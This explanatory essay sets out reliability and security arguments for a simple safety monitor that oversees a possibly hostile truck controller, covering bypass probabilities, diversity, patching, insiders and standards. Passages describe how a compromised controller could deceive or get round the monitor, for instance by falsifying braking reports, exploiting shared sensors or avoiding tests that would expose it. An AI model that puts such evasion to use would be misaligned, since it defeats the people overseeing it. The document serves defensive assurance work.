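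Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, measured the effect with thousands of programs. They collected old human-written solutions to three programming exercises and had 14 language models write new ones. They calculated how often two programs would fail on the same test. The table shows how many times more often a single program failed than a pair did.

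| Exercise, and average failure rate of one program | Expected if independent | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest cycle in a number sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 |
| Divisibility of a factorial, 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Every kind of pair did much better than a single program, but on the second exercise pairs failed together hundreds of times more often than independence would predict. On the first exercise, some pairs of a human-written and an AI-written program failed together less often than independence would predict, because their weaknesses were complementary. A designer can't assume that a pair will be complementary in this way. Almeida and colleagues caution that at very low failure rates one remaining type of fault can distort the results.

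### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by claiming that the monitor may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. This is possible because the monitor is so simple, whereas the main controller is complex and will sometimes fail. Nobody can be certain that the monitor is perfect, so the assessor estimates P, the probability that it is imperfect.

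The argument has five steps:

1. For a dangerous failure to go undetected in a short interval, the controller has to fail and the monitor has to miss it.
2. A monitor that misses a failure is imperfect. The probability of an undetected failure is therefore no greater than the probability that the controller fails in the interval and the monitor is imperfect.
3. That joint probability is P multiplied by the probability that the controller fails in the interval, given that the monitor is imperfect.
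4. Knowing that the monitor is imperfect gives no information about whether the controller will fail in this particular interval. If the controller's failure rate is F, the joint probability is therefore P × F × the length of the interval.
5. Dividing by the length gives a rate of F × P. The assessor adds M, the rate of undetected failures from mechanisms that the controller and monitor share, such as a common sensor.

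The result is

rate of undetected failure ≤ M + F × P

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) uses two urns to explain the fourth step for a pair of protection systems, one complex and one simple. One urn holds every demand that could occur, and the black balls are the demands on which the complex system fails. The other holds every program that the simple system's developers could have produced, and the black balls are the imperfect programs. The colour of the ball drawn from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other. With two ordinary programs, both failures depend on the same ball from the urn of demands, so they can't be treated as independent.

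Suppose the truck's controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours (F = 10⁻⁴ per hour), the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect (P = 10⁻³), and shared mechanisms contribute M = 10⁻⁸ per hour. The rate of undetected failure is then at most

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about once in nine million hours. This is a pessimistic figure, because the second step treats an imperfect monitor as one that misses every failure.

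Aircraft engineers already use a similar trade-off. Littlewood and Rushby cite guidelines under which a main component built to a middling standard, with a monitor built to the highest, can together meet the highest standard. Their theorem gives such rules a mathematical basis. A similar result covers needless interventions, which only the monitor can cause. If a needless intervention is dangerous, the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million. For the truck, a much higher chance is acceptable because a needless stop usually does little harm.

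### Where the proof fails under attack

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about accidental faults. If the controller is hostile, the first three steps of their proof still hold, but the fourth doesn't, because an attacker who has found a flaw in the monitor will make the controller fail when that flaw matters. The assessor must therefore assume that if the monitor is imperfect, the controller will fail then, and replace F, the controller's failure probability, with 1. The result is then just P, the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

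M has to change too. Shared mechanisms rarely fail by chance, but an attacker may be able to use them to disable or deceive the monitor. The assessor therefore replaces M with B, the probability that the attacker can bypass the monitor. The result is no longer a rate:

probability of harm per compromise ≤ P + B

If B is 10⁻², the truck's figure is 10⁻³ + 10⁻² = 1.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 90. The next table shows which improvements would change the two results.

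| Change to the truck | Undetected accidental failures | Harm per compromise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| The controller fails a tenth as often | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| The monitor is a tenth as likely to be imperfect | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1.01 × 10⁻² |
| The monitor is a tenth as likely to be bypassed | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 2 × 10⁻³ |

With these figures, a better controller reduces accidents but does nothing about attacks. Further proofs about the monitor hardly help against attacks either, because a bypass of the monitor is ten times as likely as a flaw in it. The yard should spend its money on separating the monitor from the controller.

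"Per compromise" here means "if somebody compromises this truck". The figure can't be used to predict what share of actual compromises will cause harm, because an attacker might study 1,000 different monitors, find the one with a flaw and attack only the trucks that use it. Every recorded compromise would then end in harm, even though the assessors were right to give each monitor a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) gives designers a similar target, the probability that an attacker who seeks a dangerous capability will obtain it.

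### Rare failures and unlikely flaws

A monitor that fails on one demand in 1,000 performs very differently against an attacker from a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having any flaw, even though their figures may look equally good.

A monitor that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a flaw, and an attacker who can find and create a demand that triggers it will defeat the monitor every time. Even an attacker who tries demands at random has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

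The possibly perfect monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw. If it has none, repeated attempts don't help an attacker, so the chance that an attacker ever succeeds through a flaw is at most 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about accidental failures, where the probability of perfection is a lower limit on the chance of running without failure for any length of time. However, if 100 trucks carry the same monitor, they share its flaws, so there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 100 are vulnerable.

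Adding a second unreliable monitor reduces the risk from an attacker less than it reduces the risk from accidents. In the low-sun example, both monitors fail together on 1 demand in 10,000 in normal use. An attacker who waits for low sun raises this to 1 in 100, and one who also knows which low-sun demands defeat both monitors can make both fail every time.

The advantage of perfection depends on which operating conditions it covers. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines perfection as never failing "in a specific operating environment". For the truck, that environment has to include every input an attacker can produce, including those at speeds that only the main controller would prevent.

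For the same reason, an assessor can't use the weaker notion of quasi-perfection, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017. A program is quasi-perfect if it fails so rarely that it will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand gives it a 99% chance of never failing. That may be good enough for accidents, but an attacker may be able to find one of the rare demands on which the system fails.

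A perfect monitor can still have wrong or incomplete information about the world. It can rely on a misleading sign, as on Flight 903, or miss a forklift's raised forks. An attacker who can steer towards raised forks can get past the monitor without finding any fault in its program, so the assessor has to count this possibility in B.

### Research on diversity against attackers

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the covariance formula to two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a network. Two detectors that are each good on average may miss the same attacks, so the paper recommends measuring a detector's performance separately for each type of attack. A designer can then pair detectors that tend to miss different types. But the pair's average performance also depends on how common each type of attack is, which the attackers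 control.

*Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) models two diverse protection programs, either of which can make a plant safe. In the model, a successful attack creates new conditions under which a program fails, and coordinated attacks on both programs could make the system more than ten times less reliable than independent attacks would. This is another reason to keep B separate from P, because a monitor that was perfect on delivery may not be after somebody alters it.

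Simulations in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that attackers need less effort when different versions of a program share vulnerabilities. Sharing made no difference, however, against an attacker who can exploit any vulnerability. Removing every flaw would stop such an attacker, but varying the flaws between components doesn't.

Gashi and colleagues studied a motor controller that sends encrypted messages over three channels and acts on a majority vote. An attacker who can forge messages on two channels controls the motor. Suppose all three channels use the same key, and the attacker can search enough keys to have a 10% chance of finding it. If each channel has its own key, the same effort gives a 0.5% chance of finding two. Requiring a second key reduces the risk this much because the designer chose the keys at random, so finding one gives no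 clue to the others.

They also considered encryption products with a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about and the designer doesn't. The table applies their formulas to a market with five products that look equally good.

| Flawed products among the five | Chance of losing control, same product in every channel | Chance of losing control, three different products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
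| 2 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |

Diversity protects the motor as long as most of the products are sound, but it makes spying easier, because one flawed channel is enough to read the messages. If one product on the market is flawed, diversity raises the chance of a leak from 20% to 60%. For a truck that can kill someone, protecting the motor is usually worth the added risk of a leak.

### What evidence supports a low value of P?

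Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of P between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. The strongest evidence is a precise statement of the safety property and a computer-checked proof that the program satisfies it, along with tests that reveal no failures. Some doubt remains because the statement may be wrong, the proof tools may have faults, and the proof may leave out sensors or hardware, as seL4's proofs do. If final testing or analysis reveals even one fault, the claim of perfection fails and the developer has to replace the whole monitor.

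Tests without failures provide less support than they seem to. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitor is imperfect, and the monitor then passes 10,000 random tests.

- If an imperfect monitor would fail on one demand in 1,000, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. P falls to about 1 in 200,000.
- If it would fail on one demand in a million, the tests would probably have missed it. P falls only from 10% to 9.9%.

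Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case even an infinite number of failure-free tests doesn't increase confidence in perfection, because a tiny failure probability would explain the results just as well. An attacker would look for the kind of flaw that shows up once in a million random demands, so the argument for a low value of P has to rest mainly on proof and the monitor's simplicity.

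A developer's record may also support a numerical claim. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use evidence that earlier, similar systems from the same development process ran for a long time without failing. However, a failure-free record in ordinary use is little evidence of how a system will handle inputs that an attacker chooses.

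The 2026 programming experiment suggests limits to how far such a record can be trusted. Commercial AI models wrote 1,700 C++ programs for the number-sequence exercise, and all but seven passed every test. Taken at face value, this gives a P of 0.4%. On another exercise, which asked for the prime factors of factorials, the same models produced only 151 faultless programs out of 1,700, although some of the failures may have been only formatting errors. A process that is nearly perfect on one problem can therefore be very poor on another. The number-sequence tests also covered only pairs of numbers up to 100 and 50 respectively, so a program could pass them all and still fail on a larger number picked by an attacker.

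A dishonest supplier undermines all such records. The urn model assumes that the development process draws a program at random, but a supplier can deliberately choose a black ball. P must therefore include the chance of a planted flaw. To keep that chance low, the yard needs someone independent of the supplier to check the proof and build the program.

### Claim limits

British assessors often refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below a fixed limit, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby give typical limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, and a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. The limits allow for mistakes that the detailed calculations leave out, such as a wrong requirement that affects every safeguard.

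For two protection systems, one ordinary and one possibly perfect, Littlewood and Rushby include such mistakes as a separate term, C:

probability of failure on a demand ≤ C + (failure probability of the ordinary system) × P

With C = 10⁻⁵, a failure probability of 10⁻³ and a P of 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor justifies 10⁻⁴ for both of the other figures, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total remains about 10⁻⁵. Further work on either system then hardly reduces the total. Zhao and colleagues report a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for the combined safety control systems of the British version of the EPR reactor. Such a claim requires near-certainty that no single mistake or fault can defeat all the systems together.

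Another method does not need C. An assessor who is 95% sure that the ordinary system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that P is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The assessor multiplies the two bounds to get 10⁻⁸ and adds the 5% and 10% doubts to get 15%. The mathematics is sound for accidental failures, but a regulator may care more about the 15% doubt than about the claim of 10⁻⁸.

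In an assurance case about a hostile controller, B is the number that most needs a limit. Testing can hardly justify even the truck's figure of 10⁻². By the 3/n rule, the yard could claim 1% with 95% confidence only if about 300 attempts to bypass the monitor all failed. The testers would also have to be a fair sample of future attackers, which nobody can arrange. The Red Team's six weeks with the Little Bird helicopter provided useful evidence, but far fewer than 300 independent trials. B is therefore largely a matter of expert judgement, based on wiring inspections, separate maintenance tools and a few determined attacks.

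The yard could claim a much lower figure for the whole truck only if it had another safeguard that, like a relief valve, fails in ways an attacker can neither cause nor detect. Suppose one steel post in 100 has a hidden bad weld and the rest can stop the truck at full speed. The yard can then multiply the truck's figure by 1/100 for people standing behind the posts.

### Can anyone estimate how often attacks will happen?

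To turn the probability of harm per compromise into a yearly risk, the yard would have to know how often attackers will compromise the controller. Some security specialists object that a deliberate act is not a random event, so it has no frequency.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that "deliberate" describes how an attack comes about, but the owner still doesn't know when it will come or whether it will succeed. Probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty, even if it expresses only a degree of belief. They point out that people once raised the same objection to probabilities for software failures, on the grounds that software fails systematically. They accept that the quality of an estimate depends on the attacker. Attacks by large crowds of vandals provide plenty of data, but extrapolating to a single attack by a hostile government is close to impossible.

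*Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (National Research Council, 2011), a US committee's report on sites that hold nuclear weapons, is more sceptical. It found "no comprehensive analytical basis" for defining the strategies of a creative adversary or assigning probabilities to them. The committee didn't think more precise numbers would help these sites balance cost and security, though it did recommend structured ways of thinking about risk.

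The two positions are closer than they look. Littlewood and Strigini value probabilities mainly for comparing designs and for exposing an expert's assumptions to criticism, and they don't promise accurate predictions. The truck's figures already allow such a comparison without an attack frequency, because they show that better separation helps more than a better controller.

The yard can also calculate how rare compromises would have to be. If the truck works 4,000 hours a year, the limit on undetected accidental failures is 4,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Attacks would add the same amount if compromises occurred 0.04 times a year (4.4 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 1.1 × 10⁻²), or once in 25 years. An assessor who cannot estimate the true frequency may still have good reason to doubt that it is that low, especially if the controller is connected to the internet.

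A long-term average also hides clusters of attacks. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. The yard should therefore state the accident rate and the probability of harm per compromise separately in the case. If it combines them into one figure, it should show the attack frequency it has assumed, so that a reviewer can change it.

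## How is the case kept valid, and who checks it?

The truck's figures describe the vehicle and the yard as they were when engineers measured them, and both keep changing. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide to assumptions that mislead engineers, says that assurance of a safety system is valid only while the system stays the same, but its software has to change as people find new weaknesses and new ways to attack.

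### How a sound case goes out of date

Small changes can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the yard adds a 0.6 m margin to the stopping distance, so the monitor brakes when a truck travelling at 6 m/s is 9.20 m from an obstacle. The yard later fits a different make of brake pad, and a software update makes the monitor slightly slower.

| Change | Distance needed from 6 m/s | Within 9.20 m? |
|---|---|---|
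| None | 8.60 m | Yes |
| New pads brake at 2.8 m/s² instead of 3 | 9.11 m | Yes |
| The monitor takes 0.30 s instead of 0.25 s | 9.15 m | Yes |
| Both | 9.67 m | No |

A mechanic who compared the pads with the original case would approve them, and a software engineer who compared the update with it would approve that too. But with both changes, the truck could hit an obstacle at about 1.6 m/s. Somebody has to track the remaining margin and check each change against it.

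A case can also become invalid when nobody has changed the truck. A newly published flaw in the monitor's software invalidates any claim that the monitor may be perfect. If the yard starts storing sheet glass beside the lanes, the scanner may not detect the glass.

Temporary measures often outlast their purpose. BSI gives the example of a technician who plugs a wireless adapter into a device to update it, gets called away and leaves the adapter in place. On the truck, this would give the monitor a radio link, contrary to the case's assumption that it has none. A written rule to remove such adapters relies on the technician remembering to do it. It would be safer to fit the maintenance socket with a cover that closes only when the socket is empty, and a switch that keeps the brakes on until the cover is closed.

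BSI warns that equipment registers are often incomplete, especially at large, old sites, so an assessor may analyse a system that no longer exists.

### An urgent patch to the monitor

Suppose a researcher discovers that a particular pattern of reflections makes the truck's monitor discard a scan and treat the lane as clear. An attacker could create the pattern with objects left in the yard. The supplier sends a corrected program the same day, but the proof, the timing measurements and the attempts to bypass the monitor cover only the old program. Repeating them for the new one will take ten days.

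The table compares the yard's options for those ten days, assuming a 5% chance that the unverified patch has a serious flaw of its own and, as before, a 1% chance that an attacker can bypass the monitor.

| Option | Chance that a hostile controller can defeat the monitor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old program and carry on working | Close to 100% once the attacker knows the flaw | The case is no longer valid |
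| Install the patch and carry on working | About 6% | The evidence concerns a different program |
| Keep the old program and keep people out of the lanes | Close to 100%, but nobody is within reach | Staff have to enforce the rule, and nobody can connect trailers while trucks are moving |
| Park the trucks | Doesn't matter, because the trucks can't move | The yard loses ten days' work |

Using the unverified patch is far better than leaving a flaw that attackers know about, but it is still more than five times as risky as using the verified monitor, whose figure was 1.1%. The yard should therefore park the trucks or clear the lanes until the tests are finished. An operator who can't stop the machine may have to accept the unverified patch.

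Switching something off can also create a hazard. Dstl's *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), an advisory from Britain's defence laboratory, gives a railway example in which shutting down a service under attack may deprive signallers and drivers of information they need for safety.

Designers can shorten the ten days in advance by separating the code that reads the scanner from the stopping-distance rule and preventing that code from writing to the rule's memory. A patch to the scanner code then leaves the proof about the rule valid. The brake tests also remain valid because the brakes haven't changed. But the yard must measure the reaction time again, because the patch could slow the monitor down. Engineers call such repeated checks regression testing. According to IEC, the coming third edition of the software part of IEC 61508, the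 general standard for electronic safety systems, adds requirements for it.

A common proposal is to leave the safety system unchanged and surround it with security measures that can change. BSI doubts that this can work in practice, partly because security also restricts how engineers may design the safety system. The proposal comes closer to working for the truck than for most machines because the truck's monitor has no network connection. But a firewall does not address the reflection flaw, which comes in through the scanner.

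An urgent patch gives a malicious supplier a good opportunity, because the customer is under pressure to skip checks. The yard should insist on an independent build and review even in an emergency.

### Insiders who maintain the monitor

The people who install patches can also misuse their access, though the yard can make this harder. BSI lists warning signs that a site isn't taking insider threats seriously, including shared access cards, blank cards and large groups with access they don't need.

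| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties: different people write, approve and install each change | One person changing the monitor unnoticed | The yard has too few staff, or colleagues share passwords |
| Two-person change: the monitor accepts a new program only if two people authorise it | One insider loading a malicious program | The two conspire, or the second approves without looking |
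| Signed settings: the monitor accepts only settings with a valid digital signature | Anyone without the key changing the assumed braking figure | Somebody steals the key, signs a wrong value or reloads an old signed file |
| Independent assessor | The yard approving its own mistakes | The assessor relies on documents that the insider wrote |

The monitor can reject old files if each signed file carries a version number and the monitor never accepts one lower than the last it accepted. A signature can't show that a value is right. If somebody signs a braking figure of 3 m/s² and the new pads achieve only 2.8, the signature remains valid.

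If one technician in 1,000 would sabotage a truck, requiring two technicians for each change could still let sabotage through more often than once in a million changes, because a saboteur can choose a careless friend as the second person. The yard should therefore assign the second person by rota. That person also needs independent information, because a compromised laptop could display the approved program while loading another. The monitor's own attestation, read on a separate device, would show which program the monitor has loaded.

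Two-person control should apply only to changes that weaken protection. Anyone should be able to stop a truck or lower its speed limit alone, while raising the limit should need two people. The IEC 62443 series of security standards requires dual approval only at level 4, the highest.

An insider can also change the assurance case instead of the monitor. Changing a brake test result from 2.6 to 3 m/s² would make the monitor enforce the wrong distance, yet every check of its program would still succeed. The yard can keep records that people can add to but not delete from, and give the assessor a separate copy. This protects a result once it is entered, but it would also preserve a false measurement.

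The assessor therefore has to repeat some of the tests. If an insider has falsified one of 50 tests and the assessor repeats five at random, the chance of finding the false one is only 10%. It makes more sense to repeat the most important tests, such as full braking with a heavy load, at every assessment.

An assessor also needs enough independence to report unfavourable findings. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-1, includes a new annex with minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment. A formally independent assessor may still lack competence or curiosity, or may hope for more work from the company that pays for the assessment.

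### Checking the case against data from the field

Between assessments, the yard can compare the case's assumptions with what happens in use, a practice called continuous assurance. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, already calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

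Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a way to organise this work:

1. Engineers attach labels to the claims in the case. A label can identify an assumption to monitor, a minimum level of confidence such as 0.95, or the cost of replacing the evidence.
2. While the system is running, monitors check the assumptions. A violation reopens the claim that depends on it.
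3. After an update or a persistent alarm, an impact analysis classifies the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain.
4. Engineers replace the evidence for invalid and uncertain claims, in an order that depends on safety and cost.

For the truck, one label would be attached to the claim that the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 3 m/s². The monitor would record the deceleration in every emergency stop. If it recorded 2.9 m/s², the envelope premise would be reopened and the truck taken out of service until somebody had inspected the brakes.

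Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the part of the cycle that applies before a system enters service. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one limit and halts when it passes a second. Their software automatically redraws part of the assurance case when the results of one verification tool change, but engineers link the results of another by hand. This could help with upkeep, which a survey they cite found to be largely manual, costly and error-prone. They haven't yet shown that the whole cycle works in the field.

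Automatic updates also give an insider another target, because whoever can change the model can change the argument derived from it. CAA's *Safety and Security of Cloud Computing* (2026), guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, proposes using automated tools to identify which parts of a case a change affects, but leaving the judgement to engineers. It also treats continuous monitoring as an addition to independent review. Where safety depends on a recovery mechanism, it calls for retesting at intervals that reflect the risk and after any significant change. The tests must show both that the service comes back and that the system stays safe during the failure and recovery.

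Field data are much less useful when they come from a component that may be compromised. A compromised controller can report perfect braking while the pads wear out. The yard can avoid this by taking the data from the monitor's own speed sensor and sending them out over a one-way link.

Even accurate data can mislead, because the controller decides how the truck drives. It could brake gently for months and never expose a weakness that appears only when the brakes are hot and the trailer is full. The yard needs scheduled full-braking tests under conditions that the controller doesn't choose.

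The yard can still use the controller's own reports as warnings. A report that the brakes are weak can reopen a claim and trigger an inspection, but the yard can't use a report that they are fine to support or close a claim. An attacker could send false warnings to waste the staff's time, so staff should never respond to a warning by loosening a limit or bypassing the monitor.

A real warning may not show whether the cause is a fault or an attack. BSI advises staff to investigate both possibilities at once and to respond before they know which is right. In the yard, they would park the truck, copy the controller's memory and inspect the brakes.

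### What standards and laws require

None of the main standards or laws makes a compromised controller a general starting assumption, although some come close. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Rule | Edition or date | What it requires | Must the designer assume a compromised controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, electronic safety systems | Second edition, 2010; third edition awaiting publication | Malicious acts as part of the hazard analysis | No |
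| IEC 61511, safety systems in process plants | Part 1 of 2016, amended in 2017 | A security risk assessment of the safety system, and resilience to the risks it finds | No |
| IEC 62443, industrial security | A series with separate dates | Protection that matches the attacker's skill and resources | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434, road vehicle security | 2021 | A threat analysis, a cybersecurity case and a continuing search for weaknesses | No, but the threat analysis can include it |
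| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case, independent assessment and field indicators | No |
| ASTM F3269, aircraft monitors | 2021 | A monitor and backup that limit a function too complex to assure | Nearly; the function may be wrong, but the standard isn't mainly about attackers |
| ISO/TS 81001-2-1, health software | First edition, January 2025 | A framework for safety and security assurance cases, including changes to them | No |
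| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Connected devices must not cause a hazard; control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties | Partly; a connected device may be hostile |

IEC published the current edition of IEC 61508's first part in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition will change little for systems with a hostile controller. The 2025 draft requires analysts to consider malicious acts, but leaves precautions against unauthorised people to other standards. It also allows a safety case to be used to show that a system conforms.

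IEC 61511 has not changed recently either. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), a pack of all the standard's parts, still contains the 2016 text of Part 1 with the 2017 amendment. The standard limits trust in the ordinary control system but does not assume that the system is hostile, so the limit is sensible for accidents but not for attacks. Unless the system itself meets the standard, an analyst must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

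ASTM F3269 comes closest to the truck's argument and describes much the same arrangement as the Simplex architecture. An author who follows it still has to add the worst-case timing and the separation needed to guard against a hostile controller.

ISO's health specification, *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), covers upkeep in more detail than most. It has a clause on managing changes to the case, another on security cases, and a template for AI. A manufacturer gives its case to the hospital, which extends it to cover its own network and staff. The yard could do the same with a case from the truck's supplier, as long as the extended case doesn't rely on the supplier's unverified evidence.

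The Machinery Regulation will make part of this a legal requirement for new machines. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* explains that machines will also have to record all changes, legitimate or not, to their software and configuration. The supporting standard, EN 50742, was in its final vote in October 2026. It covers updates and access control, and gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3.

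ISS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a Serbian notice of the draft, includes "malicious third-party actions" in its scope. The phrase fits an intruder better than the manufacturer, so a yard worried about its supplier can't rely on the supplier's declaration of conformity.

In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups ask to delay these provisions until 11 December 2027, the day the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the groups put the cost at more than a million euros per machine platform. European trade unions replied that the danger from remote access was not new, and that companies that had ignored it would not use the extra time well. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting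 date.

The yard would still have work to do even if it complied fully. A detailed standard is written without a particular yard or attacker in mind, and BSI points out that anyone who follows one to the letter accepts the remaining risk that its writers implicitly chose.

### The paperwork objection

Critics say that assurance cases turn into documents that satisfy an auditor and change nothing. Their best evidence is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a recently completed safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died.

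Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The independent adviser supported the case without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the dangers that led to the fire.

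Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping such cases, but said they should be short, easy to understand, and written with help from the people who operate the equipment. Defenders of the method reply to critics that the Nimrod case failed because nobody used it to look for danger, and that without any case the unfinished work would have been harder to find afterwards. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't show that assurance cases reduce accidents, because nobody has compared the same fleet with and without one.

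Differences between the assurance case and the machine are more dangerous when the controller may be hostile, because an attacker can look for them. An assessor can look for them too, by picking a claim and asking what result would make the yard withdraw it, who last tried to get that result, and whether that person could have stopped the trucks.
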